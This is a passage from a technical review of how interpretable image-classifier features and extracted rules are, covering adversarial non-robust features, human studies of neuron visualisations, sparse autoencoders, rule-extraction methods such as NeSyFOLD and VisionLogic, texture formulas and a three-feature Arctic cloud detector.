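Fingers and fur are visible, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks also use patterns that people cannot see. They start from the adversarial example, a picture changed so slightly that it looks the same to people but a network labels it differently.

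The definitions assume two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over all pictures *x* is above zero, which means the feature tends to have the same sign as the class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when someone makes the most harmful small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

To test whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the picture imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as the new class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, every altered picture looks mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

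| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If all dogs in the training set are labeled "cats", a network that learned what dogs look like would call the dogs in the test "cats". A network can label them correctly only if it learned from the invisible alterations. With random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features, as Gabriel Goh showed in a comment on the paper.

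Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. That follows for networks trained for accuracy alone, but it doesn't mean a good classifier needs such patterns, since people tell frogs from trucks without them. A rule model limited to visible features gives up some information that a network would use, but the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses as a result.

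Since then, several researchers have questioned what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with meaningful ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial pictures exploit blind spots of one particular network instead of using predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that adversarial pictures could have other causes.

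Superposition may be one reason that small alterations to a picture can make a network give a wrong answer. In the example with four neurons, adding a trace of dog and a trace of car to a picture raises the reading for "boat", although nothing in the picture looks like a boat. With hundreds of overlapping features, many tiny traces can add up to a wrong answer. Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they could calculate the most effective alteration from the overlaps. A standard attack found alterations that closely matched the calculated ones. They claim superposition is sufficient for this weakness but not necessary.

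Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in small networks that more superposition made attacks more effective and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. If this account is right, some invisible patterns consist of features that would each have a name, but a person still could not check for these patterns by looking at the picture.

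### Can people learn a feature from example pictures?

Researchers usually find out what a neuron detects by looking at the pictures that make it fire most. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much people learn from such pictures. They first examined the task that earlier studies had used. A participant sees one set of pictures that make a feature fire strongly and another set that make it fire least, then picks which of two new pictures makes it fire strongly. A participant who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

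In their control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the pictures that strongly activate a feature with pictures from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants still did better than chance. For ResNet-50, 62 people answered correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people answered correctly in 53.6% of 1,840 trials.

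Participants could choose the correct picture by elimination. In one trial from the earlier research, the pictures with the weakest response show corn. If one of the new pictures also shows corn, the other must be the answer. The participant has learned that the feature doesn't detect corn, but still doesn't know what it does detect.

Elimination explains only part of the earlier scores, which were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32 in a study by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues. It changes the ranking, because ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline. The rest of the score does not necessarily reflect a feature that participants could state. They may notice that a new picture resembles the examples in its colours or layout without being able to say what the resemblance consists of. A human-computable feature needs written steps, which participants in a multiple-choice test don't have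 to give.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two other tasks for their main experiment and applied them to six vision transformers. Instead of single neurons, they tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed activations into a larger number of features. For each feature, participants saw one artificial picture and nine photographs that made it fire strongly, along with heatmaps of where it fired. They then either clicked where they expected it to fire in a new photograph, or described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

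| Model | Trained on | Score for location (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
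| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models, meaning large general-purpose networks that others adapt to many tasks. All four scored lower on both location and agreement than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores on both, so people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand a model's features. Features that fired in a small region were easier to locate and describe. A model's accuracy on standard tests did not predict how well people understood its features, although with only six models a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed.

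Agreement between descriptions comes closest to measuring whether different people find the same value. A language model scored how similar the descriptions were in meaning. Unrelated sentences can also score above zero, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging any one of them. The location scores depend on the method used to estimate where a feature fires. A second method lowered them by 6 to 14 points but left their order broadly the same. Participants might also score well by clicking on the most conspicuous object if many features fire there, so even this task does not prove that a participant could state the feature.

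### The case for simple explanations

Olah and colleagues are much more optimistic. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believe that the typical neuron is understandable, and that even neurons that puzzle researchers at first usually have a simple explanation.

The high-low frequency detector is a learned feature that nobody had predicted. It fires when one side of a small window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. InceptionV1 has a family of these neurons, each for a different angle of the dividing line. They appear to help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. No everyday word exists for this feature, but one sentence describes it, and a person could check a condition such as "the left half of this window is sharp and the right half is blurred".

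Olah and colleagues describe seven kinds of test for an explanation of what a neuron detects, which they used most fully on neurons that detect curves. Researchers can look at the photographs that make a neuron fire, draw artificial pictures that should or shouldn't make it fire, and rotate a picture to see whether the neuron for the next orientation fires instead. They can also read the weights, or write a new set by hand to see whether it behaves like the original. These tests give far stronger evidence than a plausible name based on nine photographs, though Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many smaller weights remain unexplained and that a neuron may have rare secondary uses.

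The evidence for individual neurons is good, but the evidence for the claim about most neurons is weaker. Olah and colleagues call the main claims of their essay speculative and do not report what share of a random sample of neurons had a simple explanation. Their examples come mainly from InceptionV1. They also found the same two kinds of detector in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they describe their evidence that features recur across networks as "anecdotal".

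The results with ordinary participants do not refute them, because participants in the experiments by Colin and colleagues had 10 to 13 minutes for the whole session and could not see any weights. A feature may have a simple description that a specialist would find in a week but a newcomer would miss in a minute. Once the description is written down, others can use it if they get the same answers from it, but neither a specialist's explanation nor a newcomer's correct click shows that they would.

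### Separating mixed neurons

Polysemantic neurons are the main exception that Olah and colleagues admit, and sparse autoencoders offer a partial remedy. An autoencoder of this kind rewrites a layer's activations *x* as

x ≈ b + Σ f(i) · d(i),

where each d(i) is a learned direction, f(i) is the strength of that feature in the current picture, and *b* is a constant. There are more directions than neurons, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so each picture uses only a few. For the layer of four neurons above, a successful autoencoder would return the six pairs and report "dog" where the neurons show only that 1 and 2 are firing.

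In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to five early layers of that network. It split one neuron, which earlier researchers had been unable to classify, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and fine stripes. It split another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. The method also found curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covered.

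The method did not always separate features cleanly. From a neuron that responded to curves in two very different directions, it produced one feature for each direction and a third that still mixed them. When Gorton increased the pressure to use few features, the mixed feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the mixed feature was an error of the method. Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and gives examples but does not count how often the method succeeds. The paper also covers only early layers, where features are simple, and not the layer that contains 4e:55.

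The method makes rule conditions easier to name but increases their number. In five of the six transformers that Colin and colleagues studied, it turned 768 activations into 7,680 features. The rewritten activations accounted for between 71% and 90% of the variation in the originals, so rules that used only these features would miss part of what the network computes. Depending on the model, between 50% and 84% of the features had a reasonably close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. Leaving out the unmatched features hardly changed how well people could locate the features. People can therefore understand features that depend on the random start, and a rule may name a feature that the next training run does not produce.

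## Rules extracted from a trained network's filters

Several research groups keep a trained network's filters unchanged, convert each filter's output to a yes-or-no value, and learn rules that use these values as conditions. These rules can be much shorter than rules over pixels, because each condition stands for everything the network computes up to that filter. A reader can understand the rules only if the filters have names, and those names describe the filters less accurately than a reader would assume from the rules.

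### NeSyFOLD, step by step

In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) replace the last part of a convolutional network with a logic program. They first train VGG16 to sort photographs by scene, such as bathroom or bedroom. The network's last convolutional layer has 512 filters, each of which produces a small grid of activations for every photograph.

They run all the training photographs through the network and reduce each grid to a single number, its norm:

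a(i, k) = √(Σ A(r, c)²),

where A(r, c) is the activation of filter *k* at row *r* and column *c* for photograph *i*. The norm records how strongly the filter fired in the photograph as a whole, but not where. It also treats a strong response in one place like a weak response everywhere. On a grid of 14 by 14 positions, a single activation of 14 gives a norm of 14, and so do 196 activations of 1.

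Each filter then gets a threshold,

θ(k) = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation,

with both values taken over all the training photographs. If a filter's norm has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 8.8, and the filter counts as "on" in every photograph where its norm is higher. The result is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each photograph and a column for each filter. From this point on, a norm of 9 and a norm of 30 look the same.

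A rule-learning program called FOLD-SE-M searches the table for rules that consist of a default and its exceptions, as in "birds fly, unless they are penguins". It adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers photographs of one class and few others. If some wrong photographs remain, it learns exceptions for them in the same way. One setting limits how many wrong photographs a default may cover in proportion to the right ones, and another sets the smallest number of photographs that justifies a rule. A raw rule looks like this:

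```
target(X, '2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).
```

One extracted rule assigns photograph X to class 2 if filter 3 is off, filter 54 is on, and the exception "ab1", which has its own rule elsewhere in the program, does not apply.

To name the filters, Padalkar and colleagues use ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. For each filter in the rules, they take the ten photographs with the highest norm and keep only the part of each photograph where the filter fired. They then calculate how much of that part each labelled object fills:

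overlap = pixels in both the object and the highlighted part ÷ pixels in the highlighted part.

They add up the scores over the ten photographs and rescale the totals. The filter's name consists of the best-scoring object and any others within a chosen margin of it. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1 door1", where the numbers distinguish filters that share a name. After naming, the rule above might read:

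```
target(X, 'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

*Network Dissection*, a 2017 paper by David Bau and colleagues, introduced this way of naming filters. The usual score is intersection over union, which divides the overlap by the total area the two regions cover. Padalkar and colleagues use the same term, but their formula divides by the highlighted part alone. A filter that fires only on the rim of a bathtub would therefore get the full score for "bathtub".

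To classify a new photograph, the network computes the filters' activations, the thresholds turn them into zeros and ones, and a program checks the rules in order. A second program can print the conditions that led to the answer.

The number of conditions depends on how the network was trained. Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks with Elite BackProp, a method that rewards a few filters for each class and penalises the rest. Across seven image datasets, this cut the average rule set from 120 conditions to 36, while average accuracy rose from 75% to 78%. An earlier system, ERIC, also treats each filter as either on or off but learns its rules with a method like a decision tree. It used 211 conditions and reached 72% accuracy.

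### Conditions tested by altering the picture

Overlap with labelled objects shows only that a filter's activation and an object tend to occur together. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents VisionLogic, which tests the connection by altering the image. It works on transformers as well as convolutional networks because it uses only the final layer, where both usually compute each class's score as a weighted sum of activations.

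VisionLogic first finds the class for which a neuron matters most. It then collects the correctly classified pictures of that class in which the neuron contributed more to the score than any other neuron, and uses its lowest activation in those pictures as the threshold. If the activations in three such pictures are 2.1, 3.4 and 0.9, the condition is "the activation is at least 0.9". In networks where activations can be negative, a neuron can have a second condition for strongly negative values.

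For each class, Geng and colleagues rank the conditions from most to least frequent. A new picture gets the class in whose list its own conditions have the best average rank. They use this ranking because exact rules, which would list every combination of conditions found in a class's training pictures, may fail on new pictures. They print the result as a rule, such as "conditions 669, 844 and 489 together imply jay" for one photograph of a jay.

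The ranking determined the choice, although the result looks like an if-then rule. A person repeating that choice by hand would have to look up the picture's conditions in the lists of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for ResNet-50 each list has 567 entries on average. A picture has an average of 9 conditions for ResNet-50 and 54 for Swin, a transformer.

VisionLogic finds the part of a picture that a condition depends on by filling a box in the picture with random noise and running the network again. If the condition no longer holds, the box covered something relevant to it. The program shrinks the box step by step, then fills the rest of the picture with noise instead and checks that the condition still holds. People look at such regions from many pictures, trace the relevant parts and give them a name, such as "bird's beak".

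This is better evidence than overlap because it shows that the region affects the condition. But noise can also switch on conditions. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took 1,000 photographs for which added noise had changed ResNet-50's answer, and traced the error in 921 of them to new conditions that the noise had switched on. A condition that holds for a beak surrounded by noise may therefore hold partly because of the noise, and a picture of noise alone would be a useful control.

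*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes NeSyViT, a successor to NeSyFOLD for transformers. NeSyViT replaces the transformer's final layer with a new one. Training keeps most of the new layer's outputs at zero and pushes the rest towards 0 or 1, so that little information is lost when a threshold converts them to yes or no. One example rule labels a picture "bathroom" if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. A photograph of a beach also meets those conditions, so the rule doesn't describe a bathroom, though it can separate bathrooms from a few other known rooms.

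### Conditions on small patches

*Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that refer to small squares at fixed positions in the image instead of naming filters. The reader sees these squares drawn on the image.

A small network first learns to predict the class from one square of 7 by 7 pixels and its position. It is only 51% accurate on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 33% on CIFAR-10, but its predictions serve as features. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels contains 22 × 22 = 484 such squares. Ten class probabilities for each square plus the 784 original pixels give 5,624 features. A second, much larger network classifies the image from these features, and the rules have to reproduce its answers.

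The program builds a rule for each training image. It repeatedly adds the condition that most increases agreement with the second network, until the rule no longer contradicts the network on any training image. It then ranks the rules by how many images they cover and keeps them in that order until the kept rules cover the whole training set.

Some of the rules for digits make sense. One rule for 0 requires high probabilities of a 0 in three squares and a low value for one pixel, and it covers 3,362 training images. A rule for 9 requires three squares around the loop to look like parts of a 9. Because an 8 could meet those three conditions, a fourth requires a low probability of an 8 in a square near the bottom.

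The rules for photographs are harder to follow. One rule for trucks uses the probability of a frog in one square and of a ship in another. Boutay and colleagues suggest that the brown, grey and blue of the truck's front resemble the colours in frog pictures, and that the line between the truck and its wheels resembles a waterline. The rule covers seven training images.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

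The table compares the networks with the rules extracted from them. FER2013 is a set of face photographs, which Boutay and colleagues divided into happy and not happy. The NeSyFOLD rows show results from ordinary training, without Elite BackProp.

| Method and images | Classes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyFOLD, bathrooms and bedrooms | 2 | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 conditions |
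| NeSyFOLD, rooms | 5 | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 conditions |
| NeSyFOLD, rooms | 10 | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 conditions |
| NeSyFOLD, traffic signs | 43 | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 conditions |
| VisionLogic, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 1,000 | 80.86% | 57.83% | 62.21% | 567 conditions per class |
| VisionLogic, ViT-B on ImageNet | 1,000 | 81.07% | 64.95% | 70.46% | 1,077 conditions per class |
| Patches, MNIST | 10 | 99.61% | 98.82% | 99.05% | 1,825 rules |
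| Patches, FER2013 | 2 | 92.46% | 86.21% | 91.49% | 7,277 rules |
| Patches, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.65% | 72.79% | 76.55% | 22,233 rules |

The sizes are not directly comparable. Padalkar and colleagues count the conditions in all their rules, Geng and colleagues count the entries in each class's list, and Boutay and colleagues count whole rules, each with three or four conditions. The rules for CIFAR-10 contain about 88,000 conditions in total.

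The fidelity figures for patches are too favourable. If no rule covers a test image, Boutay and colleagues use the network's own answer and count it as agreement. This happens for 24% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Excluding those images lowers fidelity from 76.55% to about 69%. The correction makes almost no difference for MNIST, because only 2% of its test images lack a rule. The rule accuracy for CIFAR-10 must also include the network's answers for uncovered images, since the other published figures would otherwise be impossible. All the patch results come from a single run.

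Geng and colleagues make a similar adjustment for a network they call ConvNet. VisionLogic's top five guesses include the right class for 81.45% of the pictures. This figure rises to 97.23% when they leave out the 16% of pictures for which the right class's list lacks at least one of the conditions that hold. They describe this result as better than the network's 96.87%, but the comparison is unfair because the network's score still includes those difficult pictures.

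### Why rule sets grow from digits to photographs

A rule covers an average of 473 training images on MNIST, 23 on FER2013 and 6 on CIFAR-10. Boutay and colleagues attribute the difference to framing, since digits and faces are usually centered and about the same size, while a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any distance and from any side. The rules' conditions refer to squares at fixed positions, so a cat on the other side of the picture needs another rule. Decision trees over raw pixels have the same weakness.

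The number of classes matters less here. Telling happy faces from others involves only two classes but takes four times as many rules as telling ten digits apart. With three classes at a time, NeSyFOLD needed 26 conditions to separate desert roads, forest roads and streets, but 60 to separate desert roads, driveways and highways, which look more alike. Its rules were also less accurate on the second set, at 79% compared with 92%.

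NeSyFOLD's conditions do not depend on position, so its rules grow for a different reason. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes need more filters to represent them, and more information is lost when thresholds reduce each filter to on or off. The original network can combine a weak sign of a sink with a weak sign of a tile and classify the image as a bathroom. If both filters are just below their thresholds, the rules receive two zeros. Even when enough filters are on, a rule language without "at least" must list the sufficient combinations one by one, as it did for the single filter that matched a plus sign.

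A rule learner can keep its list of rules short by accepting more mistakes. FOLD-SE-M ignores patterns that cover too few photographs. For ten kinds of room, it produces 131 conditions and reaches 42% accuracy, compared with 70% for the network. The patch method requires perfect agreement on the training images and produces 22,233 rules. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different sets of images, but neither found a short and accurate rule set for ten classes of photographs.

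Elite BackProp improves the trade-off but does not remove it. It reduced the rules for ten kinds of room to 65 conditions but raised their accuracy only to 44%. For traffic signs, it reduced the rules from 418 conditions to 99 and raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, although results had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs.

### Short rules with terms that mean little

Short rules can also be unreadable. Ullah, Guzmán-Aroca and colleagues (2025), in *A novel explainable AI framework for medical image classification*, train a small convolutional network, MobileNetV2, on five sets of medical images. They summarise the activations from one of its last layers with 26 statistics, such as the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the entropy (how varied they are). Two kinds of rule model then classify the images from these statistics.

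One is a decision tree, and the other is RuleFit, which grows many small trees, turns their branches into rules and gives each rule a weight. It drops rules that add little and classifies an image by adding up the weights of the rules that apply. Because the trees are small, each rule has only a few conditions. The table shows the statistic that was most informative about the diagnosis, the decision tree's best accuracy, and the maximum rule count that worked best for RuleFit in a search.

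| Images | Most informative statistic | Tree accuracy | Limit on RuleFit's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Harmonic mean | 88.93% | 3,000 |
| Breast ultrasound | Mean | 81.53% | 2,000 |
| Brain scans | Harmonic mean | 90.83% | 2,000 |
| Lung and colon tissue | Correlation between neighbouring activations | 94.10% | 2,000 |
| Photographs of the retina | Maximum | 81.44% | 100 |

RuleFit reached 87.26% on the chest X-rays, 85.29% on the ultrasound images, 92.50% on the brain scans and 87.36% on the tissue images. The result for brain scans deserves little weight, since the 2,400 pictures in that set are altered copies of 23 originals.

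A doctor can't check a condition such as "the mean activation is above 0.4" by looking at an X-ray. Knowing whether it holds doesn't help much either, because the mean doesn't show which neurons fired. An image with signs of pneumonia and one with an unusual rib could have the same value. The best statistic for tissue images measures how closely each activation in the list resembles the one before it, but the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. Renumbering the neurons, and adjusting the connections to match, would change the statistic without changing any of the network's answers.

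Ullah and colleagues acknowledge that such statistics "may not be inherently interpretable in isolation", but defend them as structured summaries of how the network processes an image. They add heat maps of the mean, skewness and entropy to show which regions matter, and report that radiologists confirmed the maps were diagnostically relevant. The maps may well help a radiologist find a suspicious region, but they don't turn a threshold on skewness into something the radiologist can look for.

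### How well the names fit

NeSyFOLD's conditions still depend on the network, even though familiar names such as "bathtub" make them look much easier to check. The condition "bathtub(X)" holds if the norm of one filter exceeds a threshold. Replacing "bathtub" with "teapot" throughout the program would leave every prediction unchanged. If a reader sees a bathtub in an image but the filter's norm is below the threshold, the rule model treats the condition as false.

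The published accuracy, 92% for bathrooms and bedrooms, therefore applies to rules whose conditions the network checks. Padalkar and colleagues did not test whether the same rules would do better or worse if people checked for beds and bathtubs instead.

They tested whether the filters' names fit, using three sets of three scenes. For test photographs that the rules had classified correctly, they found the filters that were on in the rule that applied and looked at the part of the photograph where each filter had fired. They counted a filter's name as correct if at least one of the objects in the name was visible there.

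This test is lenient because a filter called "cabinets1 door1" passes if either object is visible. Padalkar and colleagues note that scores rise with the margin because longer names are more likely to include a visible object. Filters trained with Elite BackProp scored higher on average even though their names listed fewer objects, which is better evidence that their responses are more specific.

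The test also leaves out photographs that the rules got wrong, where a misleading name would matter most. It covers only filters that are on, but many rules depend on a filter being off, as in "not bed". The test doesn't show how often the bed filter stays off when there is a bed in the room.

VisionLogic's stricter method found some names that fit only partly. Condition 1878 in ResNet-50 responds to foxes' ears and to the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. Condition 1916 responds to a squirrel's tail and its paws. In one picture, it switched off when the researchers moved the tail, so "squirrel's tail" omits a requirement about position. Names fit better for condition 489, which responds to beaks in jays, vultures and kites, and condition 170, which stayed on when the researchers moved a fox's ears. Geng and colleagues present these as examples and do not report what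 share of the 1,944 usable conditions in ResNet-50 could be named.

The names given to filters can mislead even when they refer to the right part of the picture. Pears and Sharma (2025), in *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks*, retrained VGG16 until only a few filters in its last layer still responded. For each filter, they kept the 5% of the picture where the response was strongest, drew boxes around the patches, and gave a decision tree the area, perimeter and proportions of each box. The tree distinguished men from women in celebrity photographs with 89.6% accuracy. It distinguished cats from dogs with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the network.

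One of its rules labels a face "male" if "lip and left cheek perimeter" is above 105.305 and "left eyebrow area" is at most 7.5. Pears and Sharma reword this as a large perimeter and a small eyebrow area, but the numbers are the sizes of boxes around a filter's strongest response, not of the facial features themselves. In a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, an area of 7.5 pixels is far too small for an eyebrow, so the eyebrow condition is closer to "the filter hardly responded near the left eyebrow". A person who measured real eyebrows would be applying a different rule. For the cats and dogs, whose poses vary more, Pears and Sharma found it hard to match the boxes to parts of the body.

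Padalkar and colleagues accept that one filter may respond to several things, so the name they give a filter can list more than one object. They also argue that the rules help experts notice bias, since a strange condition near the top of the program is easy to spot. Imperfect names matter less for this use than for others, because the expert can look at the photographs behind a suspicious condition before acting on it.

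Sawant and Krejčí caution that extracted rules often approximate where a network draws the line between classes, without describing how it computes its answer. They consider this useful, but a different task from studying the network's mechanisms. The distinction matters less when the rules replace the final layers and make the predictions themselves, as in NeSyFOLD. The printed rules then describe the last step exactly, and the drawback is lower accuracy instead of unfaithful explanations, though the filters below them remain as opaque as before.

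Padalkar and colleagues also suggest, as future work, that people could write rules for new classes using filters that already have names, for example that a picture with sand and water shows a beach. This would test the names more strictly than their own inspection did, because if a filter called "sand" also responded to dry earth, the rule would classify a muddy riverbank as a beach.

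## Colour, brightness and texture as pixel arithmetic

A short formula on pixel values can completely define a feature without a trained network or a named filter. Brightness and colour have the simplest formulas, while texture formulas are longer and their results are harder to picture.

### Brightness, colour and contrast

For a greyscale image of N pixels, where x(r, c) is the brightness at row *r* and column *c*,

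mean brightness: m = Σ x(r, c) ÷ N,

contrast: s = √(Σ (x(r, c) − m)² ÷ N).

Contrast in this sense is the standard deviation, which is large when many pixels lie far from the mean. In a colour image each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (R, G and B), and

green share = (number of pixels with G > R and G > B) ÷ N.

Here are two greyscale patches of four by four pixels.

```
Stripes           Halves
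40 80 40 80       40 40 80 80
40 80 40 80       40 40 80 80
40 80 40 80       40 40 80 80
40 80 40 80       40 40 80 80
```

In the striped patch, eight pixels are 40 and eight are 80, so the mean brightness is (320 + 640) ÷ 16 = 60. Every pixel differs from the mean by 20, so the contrast is √400 = 20.

Anyone can do this for sixteen pixels, but a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176, so in practice a computer has to do the checking. A reader can still tell whether the result is plausible, because a picture with a mean brightness of 20 looks dark and one with a green share of 0.8 looks mostly green. But sometimes what people see doesn't match the calculation. A pixel with red 30, green 32 and blue 31 counts as green but looks black. In Edward Adelson's checker-shadow illusion, two squares with identical pixel values look like different shades of grey because one of them seems to lie in shadow.

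The patch with two halves also has a mean of 60 and a contrast of 20. Neither formula depends on where the pixels are, so no condition on these two features can separate stripes from halves.

### Two ways to measure texture

Texture features compare each pixel with its neighbours. Timo Ojala, Matti Pietikäinen and David Harwood introduced one of the best-known kinds, the local binary pattern, in the 1990s. Each of a pixel's eight neighbours gets a 1 if it is at least as bright as the pixel and a 0 if it is darker. The pixel's code is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a fixed weight. This is the calculation for the pixel of brightness 80 in row 2, column 2 of the striped patch.

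```
Brightness        At least 80?      Weights
40 80 40          0 1 0               1   2   4
40 80 40          0 . 0             128   .   8
40 80 40          0 1 0              64  32  16
```

The code is 2 + 32 = 34. In the other patch, the pixel in row 2, column 3 has darker neighbours only on its left, so its code is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. An image's features are the shares of its pixels with each of the 256 possible codes.

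Some codes are easy to picture. Code 34 marks a thin, bright vertical line, and code 62 marks the left edge of a brighter area. Code 181 has no everyday name; it means that the neighbours at the upper left, upper right, lower right, bottom and left are at least as bright as the centre. Code 255 is ambiguous because both a dark spot and every pixel of a perfectly even surface produce it.

The other classic method counts pairs. Robert Haralick and colleagues proposed it in 1973, and it later became known as co-occurrence. Choose a step, such as one pixel to the right, and let p(i, j) be the share of all such pairs in which the first pixel has brightness *i* and the second has brightness *j*. One statistic of this table is

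neighbour contrast = Σ p(i, j) × (i − j)².

In the striped patch, all twelve pairs differ by 40, so the neighbour contrast is 1,600. In the patch with two halves, only four of the twelve pairs differ, so the value is 533. Both patches score 0 when each pixel is compared with the one below it. A reader can still picture a condition such as "high neighbour contrast across, low neighbour contrast down", because it describes vertical stripes.

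Entropy, another statistic of the same table, is harder to picture. Its formula is −Σ p(i, j) × log₂ p(i, j), and it is high when many different pairs occur about equally often. The halves contain three kinds of pair and score 1.58, while the stripes contain only two, dark to bright and bright to dark, and score 0.92. Many people would guess that the stripes score higher because they look busier. The calculation is exact and takes a minute by hand, but a reader who sees "entropy above 1.2" in a rule could easily picture the wrong patch.

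Authors who call their features interpretable seldom say where they draw this line. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) reviewed papers from 19 conferences and journals and found 49 that claimed to generate interpretable features, only 18 of which gave a concrete definition. Four papers defined such features by contrast with the hidden features of neural networks or similar methods, a standard that any named formula, including entropy, would meet.

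### Finding clouds over Arctic ice

Arctic cloud detection is a rare case in which three hand-designed features were enough for a difficult practical task. Climate researchers need to know how much of the Arctic is under cloud, but clouds and snow are both white and have similar temperatures. In *Daytime Arctic cloud detection based on multi-angle satellite data with case studies*, Tao Shi, Yu and colleagues (2008) looked for the ground instead of the clouds. They used MISR, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite that photographs the same place from nine angles with nine cameras. A companion paper, *Detection of daytime arctic clouds using MISR and MODIS data* (Shi, Clothiaux and colleagues, 2007), gives the formulas.

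**Correlation between views.** NASA maps the images from all nine cameras onto the same ground grid. Ice and rock therefore stay in place from one view to the next, while a cloud, which is higher up, appears to shift. The program takes a block of eight by eight pixels, about 2.2 km wide, and calculates

r = Σ (f − f̄)(n − n̄) ÷ √(Σ (f − f̄)² × Σ (n − n̄)²),

where *n* is a pixel's brightness from straight above, *f* is its brightness from a camera that looks forward, and the bars mark averages over the block. The feature is the average of *r* for two forward cameras, at 26.1° and 45.6°. A value near 1 means that both views show the same pattern, so the ground is probably visible.

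Correlation fails on a frozen river or a smooth snowfield because there is no pattern to match. The second feature measures smoothness by the standard deviation of the 64 pixels seen from above. The calculation is the same as for contrast on the small patches, except that it divides by 63 instead of 64.

**Angular index.** The correlation test can also miss low, thin clouds. Clouds scatter much of the sunlight forward, whereas snow and ice reflect it more evenly. The index is (F − N) ÷ (F + N), where F is the brightness at 70.5° forward and N is the brightness from above. If F is 150 and N is 100, the index is 0.2, and if both are 100, it is 0.

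The classifier is a decision tree with three questions, which it applies to each square of 1.1 by 1.1 km:

1. Is the standard deviation below 2? If yes, the square is clear. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is the correlation above 0.75? If no, the square is cloudy. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Is the angular index below the cutoff? If yes, the square is clear. If no, it is cloudy.

The group chose the first two cutoffs by inspecting results from various scenes. No single cutoff worked for the angular index, so the program sets one for each scene. It fits two bell curves to the scene's index values, one for clear squares and one for cloudy ones, and uses the lowest point between the peaks as the cutoff. If that point isn't between 0.08 and 0.40, the program uses a cutoff from another pass over the same place.

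To test the tree, an expert labelled about 5 million squares from ten passes over Greenland, Baffin Bay and the Arctic Ocean between April and September 2002. He played the nine views as a short film in which clouds appear to move against the ground. The correlation feature thus measures something a person can see, and a reader could check it by flipping between two of the images.

The tree agreed with the expert on 92% of the labelled squares and gave an answer for every square. Of the two existing algorithms for the same instrument, one was 80% accurate and covered only 27% of the area, and the other was 83% accurate and covered 70%. The table compares the tree with the standard cloud mask for MODIS, a second instrument on the satellite. That mask also applies cutoffs to a handful of features.

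| Classifier | All 57 scenes | 32 partly cloudy scenes | 25 fully clear or overcast scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with three features | 91.80% | 88.63% | 95.39% |
| MODIS cloud mask | 91.97% | 90.72% | 93.37% |
| Squares where the two agree | 97.75% | 96.53% | 99.05% |

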